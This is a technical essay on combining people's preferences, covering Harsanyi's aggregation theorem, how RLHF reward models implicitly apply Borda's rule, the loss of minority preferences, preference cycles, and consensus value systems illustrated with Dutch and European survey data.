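The proof depends on what happens when we mix two outcomes. The group must be indifferent between two gambles if each person expects the same utility from both, so its utility can depend only on the list of everyone's utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for those outcomes. The group's is too, because it also follows expected utility theory. Other odds work the same way, so whenever everyone's utility moves a certain fraction of the way from one level to another, the group's utility must move by the same fraction. Only a weighted sum has this property (apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking), which rules out a formula with a bonus for equality, for example.

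Valuing equality can bring the Pareto condition into conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose one plan gives Jo and Kim a utility of 0.45 each, a second gives Jo 1 and Kim 0, and a third gives Jo 0 and Kim 1. A group that cares about equality might rank the first plan highest. But Jo and Kim would both prefer a coin toss between the other two, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Under the Pareto condition, the group must then prefer the coin toss too. Under expected utility theory, however, a gamble can't be better than its best possible outcome, and the group ranks both outcomes below the equal plan. So it must give up the Pareto condition, expected utility theory or its preference for the equal plan.

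*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how an AI should combine humanity's preferences, argues for giving up the preference for equality. If an AI's goals included an extra term for equality, it might make a choice that everyone opposed.

Others would rather give up expected utility theory for groups. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin can be fairer than either of its outcomes, so a group could reasonably prefer the toss to both. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about bargaining. Suppose two agents want incompatible things, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that gave one of them victory would leave the other worse off than a fight would. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, but an AI that satisfies expected utility theory can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes.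 I find this objection fairly convincing, because people often care whether they had a fair chance as well as what they got.

The result still holds approximately when a group's utility slightly violates the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if the violation is no more than a given amount, the group's utility lies within half that amount of some weighted sum of its members' utilities.

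### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Sen objected that utilities of this kind might not measure well-being. Lena's utility of 0.5 for the holiday describes how she gambles, and doesn't show that the holiday would do her half as much good as the car. Perhaps it would do her only 30% as much good, and she is indifferent because she dislikes risk. The sum of people's utilities would then not be the sum of their well-being.

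John Weymark later put the objection in formal terms. According to his summary in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005), utilitarianism needs numbers whose sizes are meaningful, but the theory Harsanyi used establishes only their order. Many other sets of numbers would put Lena's options in the same order, and the theory gives no reason to treat any one set as the measure of how well her life goes.

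Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one outcome to be exactly twice as good for a person as another. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing utility with well-being, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". The weighted sum is coherent whoever is right, so the dispute may not matter for building a coherent aggregate. It does matter if someone claims that the sum measures how well off a population is.

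Greaves accepts a different criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum and leaves the weights open. Lena's utilities can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and both scales describe her choices equally well. If we switch to the longer scale and divide her weight by 100, the group's ranking stays the same. However many of her choices we observe, they can't settle how her scale compares with other people's, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until someone decides on a comparison.

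One popular convention is to set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, and then add. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists several sets of axioms that lead to it. It treats people symmetrically, but the results depend on which options are on the table. Suppose Ola wants a library and Per wants a swimming pool. With only these two options, each gets a total of 1. Now someone suggests a casino, which Ola thinks is middling and Per detests. Per's scale has to stretch to include it:

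| | Library | Pool | Casino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ola | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Per | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

The library now wins easily, although neither of them feels differently about libraries and pools. The weights of the Swiss train travellers depended on the range of fares for much the same reason.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two men considering a duel to show what can go wrong when people don't. Each man gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to being killed, and each is 85% sure that he will win. The duel therefore has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 for each of them, and both prefer it to no duel. According to the Pareto condition, society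 should prefer it too. But they can't both be 85% likely to win. If they agreed that the odds were even, the duel would have an expected utility of −2 for each of them, and both would prefer to call it off.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity: people agree on what they prefer but not on their reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreement gives society no reason to follow it, because a shared preference isn't a reason in itself. Anyone who wants to act on the preference also has to look at people's reasons for it.

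Economists had proved that when people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, no non-dictatorial aggregate can generally satisfy both expected utility theory and the full Pareto condition. Gilboa and colleagues weakened the Pareto condition by applying it only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on, which excludes the duel. An aggregate meets this weaker condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

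Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) write in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that "tastes cannot be wrong". If that is true, it is reasonable to treat beliefs and tastes differently. Two people who trade because one likes apples and the other likes pears both gain, but if they bet because each is sure the other is mistaken, at least one of them is probably mistaken.

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem called complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose someone tosses two coins. You see that the first came up heads, and I see that the second did. We both think there is a 50% chance that the coins match, but if we told each other what we saw, we would know that they do. The weaker Pareto condition would still require society to respect a shared preference based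 on that 50% estimate.

Value systems can produce a case much like the duel. Nadia and Piet both support a plan to close the old town centre to cars. Nadia cares mainly about safety and thinks the plan will make the streets safer but hurt the traditional market. Piet cares mainly about tradition and thinks the plan will revive the market but send dangerous traffic down the side streets.

| | Weights (safety, tradition) | Effect on safety | Effect on tradition | Score |
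|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.9, 0.1 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Piet | 0.1, 0.9 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average value system | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Nadia and Piet both want the plan, but under the average value system it should be rejected. Whether this is a mistake depends on why their groundings differ. If they disagree about the facts, the plan may well be worse than either of them believes, so their agreement is a poor reason to go ahead. But Nadia may be thinking of her children's safety in the town centre, and Piet of his own side street. Then they could both be right, and using the average value system would rule out a plan that suits them both.

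### Different attitudes to the future

Aggregates can also be inconsistent over time. Economists often describe a person's patience by a discount factor, the number by which the person multiplies a benefit for each year of delay. Suppose Vera's is 0.9 and Wim's is 0.5. They have to choose together between a benefit of 10 each and a benefit of 13.5 each a year later.

| | 10 now | 13.5 next year | 10 in two years | 13.5 in three years |
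|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 10.00 | 12.15 | 8.10 | 9.84 |
| Wim | 10.00 | 6.75 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| Sum | 20.00 | 18.90 | 10.60 | 11.53 |

Vera always prefers to wait, and Wim never does. When their values are added together, 10 now ranks above 13.5 in a year, but 13.5 in year three ranks above 10 in year two. When year two arrives, the second choice will have become the same as the first, so the group will abandon its plan to wait, even though neither Vera nor Wim has changed their mind. Two years ahead, Wim discounts both benefits so heavily that he has little at stake, so Vera's patience decides the outcome, but once year two arrives he has as much at stake as she does.

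The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that when people discount the future differently, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship is inconsistent over time.

Using the average of the two discount factors, 0.7, for the group makes its choices consistent over time, but the group can then choose a plan that both members like less. Suppose one plan gives each of them 48 now and 100 in two years, and another gives each of them 140 next year. Vera values the first plan at 129 and the second at 126, and Wim values them at 73 and 70, so both prefer the first. With a discount factor of 0.7, the first is worth 97 and the second 98, so the group picks the second.

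The same conflict can occur within one person. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes someone who values work with a discount factor of 0.9 and play with a discount factor of 0.5. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, but playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20. So this person plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the two options have the same values again, so the person plays every day, which is worth only 1.00.

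Pitis proved a version of the impossibility for AI systems that serve several people or goals. To avoid it, he proposes letting the value of an action depend on what has happened before as well as on the present situation. For example, Vera and Wim's group could keep discounting from the day it made its plan. In year two, Vera's benefits would count for 0.81 and Wim's for 0.25, so the group would wait as planned. But Wim's share of the total weight would fall to 24% by then, and to about 0.3% after ten years. He, or anyone who joined the group later, might reasonably ask for a new agreement.

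### What the theorems forbid

Arrow's theorem is about procedures that must work for every possible set of rankings, so the political scientist William Riker and his followers went too far when they took it to show that the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. The rankings in a particular survey may contain no cycle, and researchers can check for one. They can also collect more than rankings, and if people share the same probabilities and discount factors, any weighted sum of their utilities will be coherent.

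Many aggregates are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which one to use. Every choice of positive weights in Harsanyi's formula gives a coherent aggregate, and so does adopting one person's value system and ignoring everyone else's. The theorems show that combining people's values coherently requires deciding how to compare one person with another, when to overrule people who agree, and how much say impatient people should have about the distant future. Two research teams with identical data could decide these questions differently and publish conflicting value systems for the same population without either making a mathematical mistake.

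## What does a single model learn from people who disagree?

Economists met this question long before anyone trained a chatbot. Much of macroeconomics treats a country's spending as the choices of one imaginary person, the representative consumer, who has the country's total income and buys everything that its residents buy. In 1953 William Gorman worked out when such a consumer can stand in for the crowd, however the crowd divides its income. Each person's demand for each good must take the form

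demand = a + b × income

where a and b depend on prices. People can differ in a, but b has to be the same for all of them, which means that everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra euro in the same way. If everyone would put 20 cents of it towards food, moving a euro from Peter to Paul doesn't change total food spending. But if Peter would put 10 cents towards food and Paul 40, the same transfer raises the total by 30 cents. The country's income is what it was before, so a single consumer with that income would have no reason to buy more food.

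Real households don't meet Gorman's condition, since poorer ones tend to spend more of any extra money on food. Economists can sometimes fit a representative consumer anyway, for instance when everyone's share of national income stays the same. But in 1992 Alan Kirman pointed out that even a representative who reproduces a country's purchases perfectly can prefer one policy to another when every real person has the opposite preference. This can happen because the representative's preferences are inferred only from total purchases, which don't show who gets what. An economist who used the representative to judge a tax reform could therefore recommend one that nobody wants. Using the average value system similarly led to rejecting a plan that Nadia and Piet both supported.

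### One score for people who disagree

To train a chatbot, developers usually show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, called the reward model, to everybody's choices together. It gives each answer a single score, and the developers then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is a pooled model, so it treats disagreement between people as noise, as if one person had answered every question and sometimes made mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

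Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the mythical user's preferences follow Borda's voting rule from the previous section. The fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an option would win against the others. Say 51 people rank A above B above C, and 49 rank B above C above A. The table shows how often each option wins, with the fitted model's predictions in brackets.

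| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% (33%) | 51% (69%) | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% (67%) | – | 100% (82%) | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% (31%) | 0% (18%) | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. If the developer drops C and everyone's preferences stay the same, A wins by 51 to 49.

This happens because the computer raises an option's score while it wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score while it wins less often. It stops when the average prediction for each option matches the average in the data. The averages can match even though every prediction here is off by 18 percentage points. For B, the predictions of 67% and 82% have the same average as the true figures of 49% and 100%. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so the option with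 the best average record must also have the highest score.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They also note that many developers replace people's answers to each comparison with the majority's verdict before they fit the model. In the example, A then beats both rivals outright and comes first. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it swaps one voting rule for another and changes the winner.

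B may be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people put A last. Borda's rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, but it can also favour bland ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. On average, people would get more out of either long or short summaries, but the medium length comes first, with just over half the votes against each of the others. As before, people can also gain by lying under Borda's rule. If the 51 people pretended to like C more than B, A would win.

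The result also depends on which options people happen to compare. In the example, the top option switches from A to B once C makes up more than 2% of the answers that the developer draws for comparison. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help. Shirali and colleagues tested for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favour each possible reply, then varied the mix of comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option changed for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough to change the ranking. These results are calculated from survey replies, not from records of people comparing options, and a reply such as "not at all likely" to buy an electric car isn't something a society chooses. They still suggest that the problem can occur outside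 contrived examples.

Chatbots probably make this problem worse, because they produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Every paraphrase of C gives B another easy win. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide when two answers are close, much as someone has to decide how finely to divide a list of values.

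### Choices that hide how strongly people feel

Borda counts depend much more on how many people prefer an option than on how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Average utility rises by 1.2 units when the chatbot mentions the grant, but most of the feedback is against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

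A cleverer way of fitting the model can't solve this, because the answers lack the necessary information. Consider two towns in which everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model:

| | Strength of preference for A over B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Eastby, everyone | +0.4 | 60% |
| Westby, 70% of people | +1.8 | 86% |
| Westby, the other 30% | −7 | 0.1% |

In both towns, 60% of answers favour A. The average strength of preference is +0.4 in Eastby and about −0.8 in Westby, so A is better on average in Eastby and B is better in Westby. If the developer doesn't record who gave which answer, the two towns produce the same data, so any method will choose the same option for both and be wrong about one of them.

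Shirali and colleagues proved that the problem arises with any two or more options and any smooth relation between how strongly people feel and how they choose. Siththaranjan and others had already proved narrower versions. In one proof, Shirali and colleagues start with a population that favours A on average. They add indifferent people until only one person in a hundred cares, and make that person care a hundred times as much. The average stays the same, but 99% of people now choose at random, and the remaining 1% can move the result by at most half a percentage point from 50%. The same changes can be made to a population that favours B. As the people who care become rarer and care more, the answers from the two populations become harder to tell apart. However many answers a method needs, it does no better than guessing for some populations.

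Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled fit does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across options and equally spread out for every option. Those conditions might roughly hold for tastes in jokes, but they don't hold for a grant that matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

As a partial remedy, they also proposed learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers used the spread and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy at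 judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method didn't require data on which instruction each person had followed. But it relied on assumptions about how the spreads behave, and with only A and B to compare, it couldn't distinguish Eastby from Westby either.

### How much the average person can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility a method achieves in the worst case, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β represents how consistently people choose. With β = 5, someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks an option worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

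An example shows where the loss comes from. For 20% of people, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, while for the other 80%, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.1.

| | Chance of choosing X | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 99.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% of people | 37.8% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Everyone, on average | 50.1% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The vote is practically a tie, although X is worth two and a half times as much as Y on average. A strong preference can move someone's chance of choosing an option by at most 50 percentage points from 50%, while the weak preference here moves it by 12. Four weak preferences therefore cancel out one that is ten times as strong. If many options tie in this way and only one of them is like X, no method can identify that one.

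Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, which is 2.5 here. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original one, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit for a given β. These are worst cases and don't show how much a typical chatbot's users lose. The limit gets worse as people become more consistent because perfectly consistent answers reveal only which option someone prefers, without the occasional slips that show the choice was close.

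A method called Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee for the average person, but it doesn't protect minorities. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote, rather than giving each answer a score. When majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Asha, Bram and Carla, it gives each option some probability. But when one option beats every other, it always chooses that option. For the 51 people and the 49, it would pick A every time, although almost half of them rank A last.

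### When a minority disappears from the total

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, asked how much a particular group loses when it has to share a reward model. They compared a chatbot trained on everyone's answers with one made for that group alone, and proved that

group's loss ≥ constant × (how distinctive its preferences are) × (1 − its share of the data)

The paper calls this an impossibility result, a somewhat strong name for the finding that a shared model can't suit an unusual group as well as the group's own model would. The formula does show that a group can be served less well for two separate reasons, because it is small or because it differs from the others.

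In their experiments, they had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, trained one reward model on both groups' answers, and varied the size of the groups. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its size.

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
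| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see no difference between the even split and the most lopsided one, even though the model goes from predicting the smaller group's choices fairly well to doing worse than a coin toss. Representativeness scores are also averages, so they can hide the same problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting several reward models. A program assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Training then focuses at each step on the group with the lowest score. In one test, the resulting chatbot beat the untrained one in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A chatbot trained on the 10:1 data won 55% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller, so the smaller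 group would have been better off with the untrained chatbot. However, the researchers seem to have used an even mix of users for their own method. The fairer comparison is with a single model trained on an even mix, which scored 56% and 52%. They used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 acted as both the users and the judge, so the experiment shows how a pooled model can lose a minority's preferences but doesn't measure how often this happens to real minorities.

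Helping the group with the lowest score also raises a measurement problem, because choices depend only on differences between scores. Suppose an answer scores 2 with retired people and 3 with students. Subtracting 2 from every score in the students' model would change none of its predictions, but the students would then have the lowest score. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under some mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities avoids this arbitrariness when choices are the only data. Anyone who wants to put the worst-off first therefore needs evidence besides choices to identify them.

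### Cycles, and descriptions that hide them

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no cycles and no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority. The example with 51 and 49 people has no cycle, so scores that rank A above B above C would agree with every majority, but ordinary fitting doesn't find them.

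Liu and colleagues also proved that if three or more people each rank the answers at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For three people and three answers, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% (rounded to 6% earlier). But a hundred answers can be divided into 33 separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − 0.944³³, or about 85%. With 300 answers, it exceeds 99%. The result still holds if some answers tend to rank higher than others, as long as the differences in quality stay within fixed limits.

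Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences, which is more than they prove. People who read the same answers usually agree that some of them are terrible, which makes cycles less likely than they would be if rankings were random. And if 300 answers contain a single cycle of three, a reward model has to get only one of their 44,850 pairs wrong. How much cycles matter in practice depends on how many there are in real people's preferences, which can't be determined from a theorem about random rankings.

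A reward model scores each answer from a list of its features, so whether it faces a cycle depends on which features it records. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers and two features, which we can call politeness and detail. The first answer is only polite, the second is only detailed, and the third is both. Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the model records only politeness, it must give the first and third answers the same score, so it predicts an even split between them although two thirds of people prefer the third. If it records both features, it can tell all three answers apart, but then it faces the cycle. To predict the two-thirds majorities, it would have to score the first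 answer 0.69 above the second, the second 0.69 above the third, and the third 0.69 above the first, which is impossible.

Dong and colleagues divide a model's error into information lost by lumping answers together and disagreement that no set of scores could fit. More detailed features reduce the lost information but tend to expose more of the disagreement. In tests on simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. It is slightly puzzling that adding detail beyond that level raised the error, because a model doesn't have to use the extra features, so its best possible fit can't get worse. The increase probably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores.

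The finding matters for value systems because three or five values describe an option very coarsely. If such a system fits a population without contradictions, the people may largely agree, or the description may be too coarse to show their disagreement.

Crude descriptions can also recreate the problem that Kirman found. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when scores depend on a fixed set of features, the best-fitting scores can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. For example, a model might score answers only by length. If longer answers are usually more accurate, people will usually choose them, and the model will learn to score longer answers higher. When the shorter answer is the accurate one, the model will still score it lower, even though everyone prefers it. The linear score in a value system also depends on a fixed set of features.

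### Which data would help

Different problems call for different data, and each kind of data leaves something for the researcher to decide.

| Problem | Data that help | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The winner depends on which options people compare | A record of how often each option appeared, so that researchers can reweight the comparisons | Which mix of options to aim for |
| Choices hide how strongly people feel | Several answers from each person | Whether two people's strong preferences are equally strong |
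| A minority disappears from the total | A record of who gave each answer | How much the minority should count |
| Majorities form a cycle | None, although measures of strength allow a ranking by average utility | Whether to follow the average or the majority |

Even two answers per person can reveal a lot. If we ask everyone in Eastby and Westby to choose between A and B twice, the towns no longer look alike:

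| | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastby | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Westby | 52% | 31% | 17% |

People in Eastby waver, while people in Westby mostly know what they want. Asking the same question more than once reveals this difference only if people consider it afresh each time, since someone who repeats a remembered answer will look more decided than they are. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled their repeated questions about kidney patients for this reason. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and then correct the fitted model. In a simulation, the correction moved the model towards the options with the highest average utility.

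It is still an approximation. The 30% in Westby who oppose A would choose B almost every time whether the strength of their preference was −7 or −20. That difference would change the town's average from −0.8 to −4.7, but researchers could not detect it with any realistic number of repetitions. They would have to ask about options in between, so that each choice was close enough for people to waver.

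Halpern and colleagues describe other sources of information. Under suitable assumptions about the form of people's utilities, asking each person to make two different comparisons, or to pick the best of three options, can reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population. How long someone takes to answer may also show how close the choice was. Ratings are the most direct source, because a model fitted to them learns the average rating of each option, but this relies on everyone using the scale in the same way.

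A more demanding approach is to have someone from every group judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues found that the comparisons on which all the groups agree are enough to recover the average preference, if the groups are equally large and follow the Bradley–Terry model. For one group with a preference of +2 for A and another with −1, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are e² × e⁻¹, or about 2.7 to 1. The exponents add when the odds are multiplied, so the sum of the preferences can be calculated from the cases of agreement. In a test with three simulated groups who liked long, medium and short texts, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The method discards every comparison on which the groups disagree, and Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, no method of this type can use those comparisons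 and still be sure of finding the average. They think it may be more practical to fit a separate model for each group and average the scores.

Most choice-based methods measure how strongly someone prefers an option by how reliably they choose it. As with the Swiss travellers, these methods can't distinguish people who care less from people who answer carelessly, so careful people count for more in the average. Even when the averaging is sound, Shirali and colleagues don't think a trained model should stand for what a population wants. They describe it as "a functional tool for decision-making".

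## How is a single consensus value system computed, and what comes out?

Researchers can estimate a value system for each person and then combine them, whereas a pooled model never estimates what any one person values. Combining them is the aggregation step of value inference. The best-known method, introduced in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2022), picks the value system closest overall to the individual ones, so the result depends on how distance is measured. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio et al., 2024) applied this method to two datasets.

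### Five people on a line

Suppose five people rate how much a night bus would improve safety, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The method looks for the number s that minimises

distance = (|1 − s|^p + |2 − s|^p + |3 − s|^p + |4 − s|^p + |10 − s|^p)^(1/p)

where p is 1 or more, and the researcher chooses it.

| p | Consensus | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
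|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (the median) | 11 | 55 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 (the mean) | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| ∞ | 5.5 (the midpoint) | 16.5 | 61.25 | 4.5 |

With p = 1, only the sum of the distances matters. Moving s slightly above 3 brings it closer to two people and further from three, so the sum grows. The same happens below 3, so the median, 3, is the best choice. With p = 2, squaring gives large distances extra influence, and the best choice is the mean, where the distances above and below balance. As p grows further, the largest distance outweighs all the others. At infinity, only the largest distance counts, so the best choice is halfway between the two most extreme people. Intermediate values of p give intermediate results (p = 3 gives about 4.8).

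Lera-Leri and colleagues combine people's groundings first and their priorities second. A value system contains many numbers, and in practice the method takes the median, mean or midpoint of each one separately. It can also give some people more weight than others.

### Are "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" the right names?

The economists González-Pachón and Romero associated p = 1 with Jeremy Bentham and p = ∞ with John Rawls. Lera-Leri and colleagues follow them and call the first setting utilitarian and the second egalitarian, though neither name fits very well.

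Utilitarians want the largest total well-being. Minimising the sum of distances (p = 1) achieves this only if each person's loss is proportional to the distance between the consensus and their own view, at the same rate for everybody. If losses grow with the square of the distance, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assume in their own method, the mean gives the best total, so p = 2 would be the utilitarian choice. "Majoritarian" would be a better name for p = 1, because it gives the median, which doesn't depend on how far away the outvoted people are. If the person who answered 10 had answered 4, the median would still be 3.

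Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, give the example of a city choosing between a car park and a bike lane. They say that p = 1 favours the car park, which maximises welfare, because most residents drive. But the conclusion about welfare follows only if drivers and cyclists have about as much at stake. If the car park saves drivers five minutes and the lane saves cyclists from serious injury, a utilitarian could easily prefer the lane.

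The term "egalitarian" is misleading here because Rawls was concerned with people who have the least income and opportunity, while setting p = ∞ helps whoever has the most unusual values, who might be rich. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, and an intermediate p to make up for low turnout among poorer residents. This works only if people with restricted mobility, or poorer residents, hold unusual values. If their values are close to the median, a higher p gives more influence to other people. Giving those groups a larger weight would be more direct.

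### The Dutch energy consultation

The first dataset comes from the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, where researchers had estimated people's value systems from their points and written reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues used 795 of these value systems. Each contains a ranking of the five values and a yes-or-no grounding for the six policies. The table shows each value's position in the consensus ranking, with 1 the highest.

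| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With p = ∞, all five values tie at 3, halfway between first place and last. The same tie occurs in any survey where, for each value, at least one person ranks it first and at least one ranks it last. This is very likely among hundreds of people, so we can learn almost nothing about the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân from the tie.

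The consensus grounding has a similar problem. With p = 2, each entry is the share of participants for whom a value supports a policy. The three largest are leadership as a reason to let the municipality take the lead (45.2%), self-determination as a reason to leave things to residents (39.6%), and nature as a reason to concentrate large-scale generation in a few places (34.9%). No entry reaches 50%, so the median answer for each is "no", and the consensus with p = 1 is that no value supports any policy. With p = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because each received at least one yes and one no.

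Neither extreme can guide a decision about energy, because under the linear score p = 1 gives every policy zero and p = ∞ gives every policy the same positive score. Yet the participants clearly preferred some policies to others. On average, they gave 29 of their 100 points to letting the municipality take the lead and fewer than 5 to becoming a major energy supplier.

The mean (p = 2) does much better. With equal weights on the five values, its grounding ranks the policies in almost the same order as the average points do, with only the fourth and fifth places swapped. This match is a little less impressive because people explained only the policies to which they had given points, so the grounding partly reflects which policies were popular.

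Lera-Leri and colleagues also measured how far the consensus was from individuals. In the rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest disagreement from 3 places to 2 and raised the average disagreement by 8%. In the groundings, the largest disagreement fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average rose from about 0.09 to 0.5, which means that everyone's grounding was about 0.5 from the consensus. They call the rise in the average sevenfold, though their published averages imply a little over fivefold.

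### Religion and permissiveness in Europe

The second dataset is the 2017 European Values Study, with each of 34 countries treated as one individual. A country's weight on "religiosity" is the share of its people who say religion is important in their lives, and the remaining share is its weight on "permissiveness". The grounding records how the religious and non-religious people in each country judge divorce and same-sex couples as parents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

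Lera-Leri and colleagues call this a simplified illustration, which is fair because the labels are rather loose. For example, a strict atheist with traditional views counts in favour of permissiveness. Germany's weight of 0.36 on religiosity means that 36% of Germans find religion important, not that a typical German gives it a weight of 0.36.

The method was run twice, first with all countries weighted equally and then with each country weighted by its population. The scores for same-sex parents below come from applying the linear score to the published results.

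| p | Religiosity, countries equal | Same-sex parents, countries equal | Religiosity, by population | Same-sex parents, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | 0.444 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | −0.13 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | −0.12 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

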